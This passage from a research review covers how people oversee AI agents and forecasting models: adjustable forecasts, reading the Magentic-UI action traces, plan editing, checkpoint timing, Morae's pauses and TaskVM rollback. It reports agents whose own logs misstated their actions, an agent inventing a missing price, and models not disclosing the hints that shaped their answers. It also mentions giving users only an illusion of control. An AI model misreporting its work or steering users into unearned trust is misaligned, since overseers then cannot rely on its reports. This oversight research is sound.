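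| Did not see the charts | 60.2% |

The difference of 22.8 percentage points for adjustability was statistically significant. The difference of 3.7 points for transparency was not, though transparency may still have had an effect. A standard calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points fewer people choosing the transparent model to 18 points more. For adjustability, the interval runs from 9 to 37 points in its favour. Control probably had the larger effect, but the intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't prove it.

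Errors fell with more control, and in every row they were somewhat lower for people who had seen the charts:

| Average error, in bicycles | Saw the charts | Did not | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not adjust | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Could use the model freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Adjustability had a significant effect, and transparency again did not (*p* = 0.09). Even people who could use the forecasts freely did worse on average than the model. But 68 of the 280 participants had smaller errors than the model, and 67 of those had access to its forecasts.

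Free use gave the lowest average error in Bohlen's study, whereas limited adjustment did better in the third student study. This is probably because nobody in Bohlen's free-use groups could refuse to see the model's forecasts, while about a quarter of those with limited adjustment rejected the model and worked alone. The difference between free use and limited adjustment was not significant.

Bohlen and colleagues also wanted to know whether transparency makes control unnecessary or helps people use it better. They found no sign of either in the errors, because the effect of the charts did not depend significantly on how much people could adjust. They did not report the same test for people's choice of model, so it remains unclear whether transparency made people without control more willing to accept the model.

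The sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of transparency on errors as small as the one they observed.

The charts also provided only limited transparency. People saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone studied them. The charts described how the model worked in general, much like AuPair's tutorial, and did not explain individual forecasts. Someone deciding whether to adjust a forecast for a rainy Tuesday evening would have had to remember several charts and combine them. An explanation beside each forecast might have helped more.

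### Acceptance without protection

If people accept an algorithm as readily when they can adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they can adjust them by ten, a designer can gain their acceptance with a control that barely affects the result. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future researchers try giving users only the illusion of control, so that they accept the algorithm without making its forecasts worse. Kocielnik's slider may already have worked this way.

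Such a control is harmless only if the algorithm is more accurate than the user. Suppose the model in the student task were off by an average of 34.5 percentiles, ten more than people working alone. Raising its use from 47% to 70% would then increase the average error by 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 percentiles. Even if everyone who used the model moved each forecast two percentiles closer to the truth, their corrections would reduce the average error by only 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 percentiles. People might refuse a model they knew to be that bad, as Dietvorst and colleagues recognise, but outside an experiment they may not know its average error.

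The experiments also provide the best reply to this objection. Their models forecast better than most participants, so limited control helped people by persuading them to use a good model and keeping them close to it. In the third student study, people who chose limited adjustment changed the model's forecasts by 5.0 percentiles on average, compared with 7.7 for those who chose free adjustment, and they made smaller errors. The limit stopped users from making an accurate model much worse, but to protect themselves from the model's errors, they would have needed to recognise bad forecasts and have enough control to correct them.

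More control alone may not provide this. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same student task with 292 people, mostly from a Swiss university. Participants chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it without limit, that share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in the forecasts they submitted.

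Participants who could adjust the recommendations rarely corrected large errors. They were less likely to change recommendations with large errors than ones with small errors, and when they did change the worst recommendations, they tended to make smaller adjustments.

Sele and Chugunova tested people's ability to find errors with little information. Participants had the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback. A student with excellent prospects on paper may have done badly for reasons the profile didn't show, so a forecast that was far too high would have looked reasonable.

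People can improve on an algorithm's forecast when they have information it wasn't given. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites case studies in which managers identified and corrected poor statistical forecasts. It also notes that people who select forecasting models often avoid the worst ones, even if they don't find the best. A sales manager who knows about next month's promotion may need to change a forecast by 40%, which a 2% limit on adjustments would prevent.

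### From forecasts to actions

People can make a forecast slightly more accurate by adjusting the number, but many of an agent's mistakes can't be partly corrected. If an agent is about to send a contract to the wrong client, a small amount of control, such as permission to edit the greeting, doesn't prevent the mistake. The contract also can't be unsent, whereas a bad forecast in these experiments had no effect beyond costing a participant part of a small bonus.

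Checking took almost no effort in these experiments as well. Each student appeared on a separate page, and people who could adjust the model saw its forecast when they had to enter a number. An agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions while its user is doing something else, so the user must choose when to check. To edit the agent's plan, the user must also foresee how a change will affect later steps.

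Accepting the model also saved hardly any work. In the first two student studies and in the share-price experiment, people who chose an unchangeable model still had to make all their own forecasts, even though only the model's forecasts then affected their pay. Six of Eager's seven users let it take over though they disliked losing control, perhaps because it would finish a tedious job for them. People with forty subject lines to copy may therefore be more willing to accept an agent they can't adjust than the participants in these experiments, 32% to 51% of whom accepted an unchangeable model.

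## Reading a computer-use agent's record of its actions

People in the forecasting experiments judged one number at a time, but someone checking a computer-use agent's work afterwards has to read an action trace that may cover a dozen web pages and some code. Researchers at Microsoft used an agent called Magentic-UI to study how well people find mistakes in such a trace.

### What a Magentic-UI user sees

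Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype that can browse the web, write and run code, and handle files. Suppose a user asks how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The screen shows:

1. A plan, which is a short list of steps in plain English. The user can edit it and must accept it before the agent starts.
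2. A text entry for each action the agent takes, grouped under the steps of the plan.
3. A summary of each step. When the agent finishes a step, its entries fold away, and the user can open them again.
4. A live browser beside the text, in which the user can watch the agent or take over.
5. Screenshots from earlier in the run. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.
6. A final answer, with any files the agent has made.

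Magentic-UI typically takes an action every five seconds. On a set of web tasks, its median run took 114 seconds when the answer was right and 237 seconds when it was wrong. At that rate, the runs contain roughly 23 and 47 actions, so users tend to have about twice as much to read when there is a mistake to find.

### Sixteen wrong results in 31 attempts

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this trace, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

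In the first study, people new to Magentic-UI ran three tasks at once. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving on aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

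The one failure with the pizza order came from a participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The agent writes the log itself, so any mistake it makes about what it did also appears in the log.

In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although the heading was visible. In the aquarium task, noticing a mistake was not enough to fix it. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised it and one because they happened to be watching. Both asked for the residents' price, but the agent failed to provide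 it.

Some participants had doubts but didn't follow up on them. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Mozannar and colleagues report survey results from what appears to be the same study. Participants rated the program's usability at 75 out of 100, and nine of the twelve found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. About half of the results were wrong, which these ratings do not reflect.

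The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and they tested an agent from 2025, so these are not general failure rates. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

Participants in the first study complained that the text was long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore made three shorter displays by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
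- The citation display explained the answer in a short text. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
- The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would not bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge whether finished answers were right. They could also open the full trace.

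| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers confirmed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The flowchart probably did worst because it showed which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. In the aquarium task, a box labelled "find youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up. Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the steps seemed logical, or that they would have taken the same ones.

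The specification drew attention to what the agent had assumed or failed to find. One participant said that the other two displays conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". But the specification separated the facts from the order of events. People opened the full trace eight times to understand the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

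The ranking of the displays is uncertain because each was paired with different tasks. Only two of the three answers per display were wrong, so one unusually misleading answer could account for much of the gap between 9 and 15. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for some tasks, a rule they added during the study.

Participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least on average. But eight of them also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and this group put the full trace first because of its detail.

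### Finding errors faster without finding more

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption opened the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

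| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size, Hedges' *g*, measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. People who found an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, and their times typically differed from the average by about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62, using the figures before rounding, gives 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means that people took less time with the new display.

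By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 means that a randomly chosen time with the new display has about a two-in-three chance of being shorter than a randomly chosen time with the ordinary trace. With no effect, the chance would be one in two.

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display than with the ordinary trace. Both extra correct judgements were on right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. The new display did not measurably help participants catch errors, since the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

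People who missed an error were 1.2 points more confident with the new display than with the ordinary trace. Among those who accepted an answer, confidence was 1.4 points higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong with the ordinary trace, but about the same with the new display. A user who rechecks only the answers that feel doubtful would therefore miss some mistakes with the new display that they would have caught with the ordinary trace.

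The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met also got a tick.

All these estimates are rough because the study had only twelve participants. The 95% interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't establish that the display makes no difference. For time, it includes zero. The time figures also cover only the errors people found, and they may have found different errors with each display.

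The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. It is based on eleven missed errors with each display and was calculated as if these were independent, although some must have come from the same person. The study gives good reason to test for false confidence before releasing such a display, but it can't be used to predict how large the problem will be.

### Why a sensible trace can mislead

It is reasonable to judge an answer by how the agent reached it, because a bad method rarely gives a good result. But modern agents usually follow sensible steps even when they are wrong. Suppose the steps look reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, seeing reasonable steps raises the probability that an answer is right only from 50% to 53%.

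The decisive evidence is in details such as the source of a price or a box the agent left unticked. A trace that lists every detail is too long to read, but a summary can leave out the one that matters. In the third study, participants often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Participants also had no easy way to see what the agent had not done. One participant reported being able to check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

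Users' criteria also changed. Several people in the first study added items to their order after seeing the menu, and one accepted five of six tuna recipes as "probably good enough". Three noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, and variously wanted the average, the highest price or the weekend price. An answer can therefore match the question the user typed but not what they want by the time they read it. Only the user knows which of the agent's assumptions are unacceptable, even when the agent lists them.

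### Waits too short for checking

Users could look for mistakes while the agent is working. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the traces illegible, and watching often felt like wasted time. If they left, they didn't know when to come back, because a run could take five seconds or an hour.

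Pu and colleagues then asked sixteen people to build small web tools or make short videos with agents. The median wait was about 75 seconds, and participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, people needed about four minutes to find an error, even with the finished trace and nothing else to do. The tasks were different, but a typical wait in Pu's study seems too short for a thorough check.

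Each participant also did one task with Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent that listed decisions the user had not specified and suggested ideas to explore. With Sidecar, time in other tabs fell to 13%, and six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, but the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

The experiment did not measure whether people caught more errors overall or produced better work. The tasks were also creative, and extra ideas were welcome. People usually delegate a tedious job so they can stop thinking about it, and they would probably mind the extra effort more.

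### Long reasoning traces

Many language models produce a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. Interfaces may show the whole trace, a summary of it, or nothing. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated one model's long traces as harder to understand and more tiring than summaries of them.

Pu and colleagues cite *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment in which 559 people solved ten logic problems like those on American law school admissions tests. They had help from an AI that got five of the ten right. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

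Neither kind of reasoning improved people's scores, though Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both would. People who saw summaries trusted and enjoyed the AI more, but scored about the same as those who saw only answers. People who saw the full reasoning scored lower. All three groups overestimated how well they had done, and the full-reasoning group overestimated the most.

The result for summaries is more reliable because GPT-5 produced the answers for both the summary group and the answer-only group. The full reasoning came from a different model, chosen because it exposes its complete trace, and only the full-reasoning group had to press a button to get the answer. Either difference could have lowered that group's scores.

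Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check an answer for themselves. Groups of 25 judged AI answers to difficult science and maths problems, half of them wrong. The accuracy figures in the paper give these acceptance rates:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
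|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their data, however, the full trace mostly raised acceptance of right answers, although it did not help people reject wrong ones. Only the arguments for and against the answer noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%. With about a hundred wrong answers per group, that is a difference of only about six answers.

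A trace can also leave out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints planted in the traces changed models' answers, but that the models generally did not acknowledge this when asked.

### One highlighted click and fifty recorded steps

Eager's users could check a green highlight at a glance because they already knew what they were about to click. Someone reading a trace afterwards didn't choose the clicks, so for each entry they have to work out what the agent was trying to do, whether that was the right thing to try and whether it succeeded.

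Suppose a record has fifty steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so skipping the check is risky. At five seconds a step, reading the whole record takes over four minutes, and the reader may still not recognise a mistake. Checking one highlighted click takes about a second, but the user learns only about that click.

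Neither display shows what the agent leaves out. Eager's highlight didn't show where a loop would end, and Magentic-UI's log had no entry for the recipes the agent never scrolled to. For repetitive work, the result may be easier to check than the trace. A user who delegated forty subject lines can count the lines and compare a few with the original emails. The result of the aquarium calculation can't be checked this way. The tuna recipe task was the closest to repetitive work in these studies, and comparing the agent's list with the website's appetiser section would have revealed the missing recipes.

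Magentic-UI can also save a finished run as a plan and reuse it for recurring tasks, such as booking a shuttle to work. The researchers did not test this feature, and the participants' sessions lasted only an hour. If a user overlooks a wrong pick-up point in the first booking, the saved plan could repeat the mistake every day, much as one unchecked prediction led Familiar to upload the same file sixty times.

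## Editing the plan, checking midway and undoing

A user who finds a mistake in a finished action trace still has to repair it, and by then the agent may have taken twenty more steps that depend on it. The user could instead correct the plan before the agent starts, check at a few points while it works, or undo any mistakes. Researchers have tried all three approaches with language-model agents on tasks such as paying a credit card bill, filling a shopping cart and moving a meeting.

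### Correcting the plan before the agent starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than 2026 models. It first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as creating an alarm.

The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they had to approve each action before the agent performed it, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who had to approve actions could also send feedback or specify a different action. Participants earned five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

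Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it left out one transaction. The user could fix the plan by clicking "Split step" and filling in the new step.

The table shows the percentage of correct results.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
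|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Sound | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The currency task could succeed only if people fixed the plan by editing it, but few managed to. In the alarm task, editing did harm because people changed a plan that was already right. Experts rated all three sound plans 5 out of 5 before editing, and gave them average ratings between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards. Editing could only make these plans worse, and participants had no reliable way to tell which plans were already perfect.

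Approving actions helped most with the trip task. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who had to approve the choice got the right result nearly a quarter of the time, compared with 6% or less for those who didn't. Most still ended up with a wrong trip despite the chance to reject the itinerary. The request contained eleven details, including dates, sights and a limit on hotel prices, so checking the itinerary against it took some care.

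Even when the agent started from a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 runs ended wrongly. In almost all of these, the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action, which a more careful plan would not have prevented.

### Why involvement did not calibrate trust

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if the person trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a lower-rated one. All four groups scored about 50%. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored the same, since half the original plans were sound. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one.

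The researchers attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. Even the flawed ones were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine". Readers of action traces likewise accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed logical.

However, this measure is unfair to some participants. It counts people who trusted the flawed credit card plan as wrong, but they had good reason to trust it, since it led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. The faultless trip plan led to the right result only 6% of the time, yet people who trusted it are counted as right. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing people's trust in the execution with whether the result was correct. The groups scored between 64% and 66% on that measure, so involvement made no difference there either.

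Editing plans made people less confident in the plans, and approving actions made them less confident in the execution. Both also made the work feel more demanding. Their lower confidence did not make people better calibrated, because they became no better at telling when the agent was right. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging results (the correlation between experience and calibration was −0.20).

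Participants could not go back to the plan once the agent had started, which made correction harder than it needed to be. Someone who noticed during the currency task that a transaction was missing, for example, couldn't add a step for it. An interface that allowed this might have produced better results. A stronger agent would also write fewer flawed plans, so users' edits would have less chance to help and more chance to do harm.

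### When to check a long task

If some mistakes appear only once the agent is working, the user has to check during the run or after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing images. When people checked only at the end, they usually went through the same cycle:

1. They confirmed the result by comparing the final screen with what they wanted.
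2. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
3. They corrected the agent by explaining what to do differently.
4. They waited while the agent redid that step and everything after it.

Seven of the eight participants were unhappy with checking only at the end. One had watched the agent drift far from the request and wished it had stopped earlier to ask. But checking every step was no better, and another participant would have preferred to do the task by hand.

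The researchers modelled this cycle to place checks where they minimise the user's expected time. Horvitz's formula for LookOut dealt with one action at a time. In a long task, an early mistake also spoils the steps that follow, so it does more damage the longer the agent continues before anyone notices.

Suppose an agent edits an image in eight steps and gets each step right 90% of the time. Three actions take ten seconds each: the user confirming the result so far, the user inspecting one step to find an error, and the agent redoing one step. These figures are invented, and the three times are equal to keep the arithmetic short.

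Let *n* be the number of steps since the last check and *p* the chance that a step is right. If the first mistake is in step *m*, the user inspects *m* steps and the agent redoes *n* − *m* + 1. Together that makes *n* + 1 steps, wherever the mistake is. The expected time for one round of checking and repair is therefore:

10 × [1 + (1 − *pⁿ*)(*n* + 1)] seconds

With a single check at the end, *n* is 8. The chance of a mistake is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and finding it and redoing the work takes 90 seconds. The expected time is 10 + 0.57 × 90 = 61 seconds. With checks after the fourth and eighth steps, *n* is 4 for each check. The chance of a mistake in each half is 34%, and repairing it takes 50 seconds. Each half takes 10 + 0.34 × 50 = 27 seconds, or 54 seconds for both.

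The agent can also go wrong again when it redoes a step, which means another check and perhaps another repair. Zhou and colleagues account for this by working backwards from the last step, so that the time for each repair includes the expected time for everything still to come. In the example, this increases the advantage of checking midway:

| Checks | Time for the first round | Time including further rounds |
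|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 61 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Two, every four steps | 54 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Four, every two steps | 63 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Eight, after every step | 96 seconds | 107 seconds |

The times leave out the agent's first attempt at the eight steps and the time the user spends explaining each correction.

Two checks are best here, but the best number depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the first round takes 17 seconds with one check and 24 seconds with two, so a single check at the end is better. The full model allows a different accuracy for each step, so it places more checks around the steps that tend to fail.

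The model makes three strong assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong, the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip to the likely trouble spot, and a user who checks will notice any mistake. In the last trace-reading study, however, people caught only about half of the wrong answers. A user who misses a mistake at a checkpoint not only loses a chance to correct it but also treats everything before that point as correct and starts any later diagnosis after it.

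### What midway checks saved

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. They supervised each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with checks where the model placed them. Both runs had a mistake at the same point. One extra run per person contained no mistake, so that people wouldn't always expect one.

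Midway checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). They saved about 48 seconds in shopping, 17 in image editing and 49 in the cooking game. When the mistake occurred mattered more than which task it was in. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because people only had to consider the latest steps. Waiting for the agent took 78% of the total time, so most of the possible time savings come from avoiding repeated work.

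Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred midway checks, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference. Most of them (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Some said that when they discovered an error only at the end, they didn't know where to start looking.

The time comparison uses pairs of runs in which both contained a mistake, so it measures the time midway checks save when something goes wrong, which is more than they save on average. The probabilities used in the model imply that roughly a third of such tasks would finish without an error, and in those runs every extra check only adds time. The average saving would be even smaller with a more accurate agent. The study measured time and preference, not how often people overlooked the mistake, so it doesn't establish that midway checks led to better results.

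The timing of the model's checks did not match participants' sense of when to check. Participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected to check it rarely, but the agent often failed at it, so the model added checks. These could feel excessive to someone who thought the task was easy.

### Pausing when the choice depends on the user

Zhou's model doesn't cover choices that aren't wrong but that the user wouldn't have made. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest sparkling water, and a shop sells three flavours at the same lowest price. An agent that picks any one of them has followed the instruction. A sighted user might notice the other two on the screen and object, but a blind user may never learn about them.

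In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but only 189 were right. It had failed at 113. In the other 182, it had made a choice that the user should have made, either because the request left something out, such as a travel date, or because several options fitted. When the researchers reviewed a sample of tasks with the participants, they found that the participants had not known there was a choice in 95% of the ambiguous situations.

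Plan editing is limited because some problems only appear once the agent starts work. If the plan is "sort by price, choose the cheapest, add it to the cart", neither the user nor the agent can know that three products tie for the lowest price until the agent has opened the page.

The researchers then built Morae, an agent that looks for such choices while it works. At each step, a language model generates questions, such as whether several items fit the request or whether a required detail is missing, and answers them from the page and the record of earlier actions. If there is an open choice but too little information to make it, Morae continues until it has found how the options differ. In the example, it sorts the products by price, then pauses and shows the tied products with their flavours and ratings in a short form that works with a screen reader.

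The researchers tested the timing of Morae's pauses on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. They compared Morae with Operator, the web agent that OpenAI offered in 2025.

| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Needed pauses made at the right step | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Pauses that were needed and well timed | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Success on tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that needed none | 44.8% | 55.5% |

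Morae paused at more of the points where it should ask the user, but about four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. It also did worse than Operator on tasks where there was nothing to ask. Overall, the two succeeded about equally often.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then used three agents for tasks in an online shop, a calendar and a document editor. The third agent was TaxyAI, the open-source one that Morae was based on.

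| Average per person | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Completion time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it was the slowest agent. They accepted the delay because they used it to make decisions that the other agents had made for them. By contrast, the extra clicks that annoyed some users of Jameson and Schwarzkopf's conference website gave them no new information about the talks.

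Morae's results can't be attributed to the pauses alone, because it also played a sound for each action, confirmed when a task was finished and ran in the user's own browser. Operator showed pictures of a browser running elsewhere, so participants could not easily check its work with their screen readers. Sighted users would probably gain less from Morae. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone and suggested letting users set how often it pauses, which earlier agents allowed through their confidence thresholds.

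### Undoing changes after the agent has acted

The last option is to let the agent finish and repair the result. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a project briefing that has to move by one day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight the user has already booked must not. If something goes wrong halfway, the user needs to know which changes have taken effect and which of those can still be reversed, and a list of planned steps doesn't show either.

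The researchers' system, TaskVM, shows a table of facts beside the applications in which the agent is working. For each fact, the table shows the value now on the screen, the value the user wants, and whether the fact must stay unchanged. When the user edits a wanted value, the agent carries out the change by clicking and typing. A separate run of the model then checks new screenshots, so the agent's own report isn't enough to close the task. Before a rollback, TaskVM lists the changes it can reverse and marks those it can't.

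In the main study, 37 people used TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. Both replayed the same recorded runs of the agent, with the same errors at the same moments, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the interface.

| | TaskVM | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Perceived control over recovery, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Median time to intervene | 85 seconds | 66 seconds |
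| Rollbacks | 17, by 11 people | 4, by 2 people |
| Successful interventions by the end of the trial | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

The increases in trust and perceived control were statistically significant. People intervened more slowly with TaskVM, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They did 13 of the 17 rollbacks without being told to, outside the two tasks that called for one. Making undo visible apparently made people more willing to use it.

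The equal number of successful interventions is hard to interpret and can't show that the two interfaces work equally well. In each condition 18 people succeeded, but nobody succeeded in both. If success with one interface had nothing to do with success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded twice. The lack of overlap suggests that something about how the study assigned or scored the tasks decided who succeeded. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to individual behaviour and use the equal totals only to argue that neither interface had easier opportunities.

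The study also compared participants' confidence with their understanding. At certain points, they rated how sure they were that they understood the state of the task, then answered three questions about it, such as which changes had already taken effect.

| | TaskVM | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Got all three answers right | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 45.0% (9 of 20) |
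| Confidence minus accuracy | 13.2 points | 25.8 points |

People were equally confident with both interfaces. The gap between confidence and accuracy was narrower with TaskVM because more of them answered correctly, but the difference was only three sets of answers. Only eight people answered questions under both interfaces, and among them the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy. These results only weakly suggest that TaskVM helps people understand what has happened.

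The rise in trust is better established, but it may not be deserved. The agent was equally reliable in both conditions because the runs were recordings. TaskVM's users had a better way to recover, which is a sensible reason to trust the whole system more, but the replay could not test whether recovery would have worked.

A separate benchmark without human users tested rollback. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six attempts, so users can expect its undo button to fail sometimes. Two agents that ran on the same model but had no rollback function restored it in none of eight. TaskVM also met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for the other two, but took more than twice as long.

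### Confirmation, takeover and stopping in products

Commercial agents in 2025 left users to do most of their checking at the end. Zhou and colleagues tried nine of them, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's computer-use feature and Manus. Most paused only when they lacked something they needed, such as payment details. Some listed each step with a link to its screenshot, some had a slider for moving through the recording, and some offered only the recording. These features help users review what an agent has done, but users have to decide when to look.

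Users of Operator could watch the browser live and take over at any time. This was little help to the blind participants in Peng's study, who couldn't follow the live picture. An agent that pauses only when it is stuck also won't pause in the most awkward cases. It can choose between three equally cheap drinks, or message the wrong contact named Anna, without getting stuck.

An agent may already be preparing its next action when the user clicks the stop button. When the user pauses TaskVM, it halts at the end of the current step. If the user then edits the task or changes the goal, TaskVM gives the task a new version number and discards any action that arrives later but was prepared under the old number. TaskVM passed the benchmark's test of pausing and stopping in all 36 tasks. But stopping doesn't undo actions the agent has already carried out, such as sending a message.

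### What can still be corrected

Yang and colleagues divide actions into three groups. Undoing a reversible action, such as an edit to a draft, removes its effects completely. A compensatable action has a lasting effect that a further action can offset, as when someone sends a cancellation after a mistaken announcement. After an irreversible action, such as completing a payment or deleting an archive, the agent can't restore the earlier state.

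| Action | What helps afterwards | What has to happen before |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a form without submitting it | Clearing or editing the form | Nothing |
| Moving a calendar entry that nobody else can see | Moving it back | Nothing |
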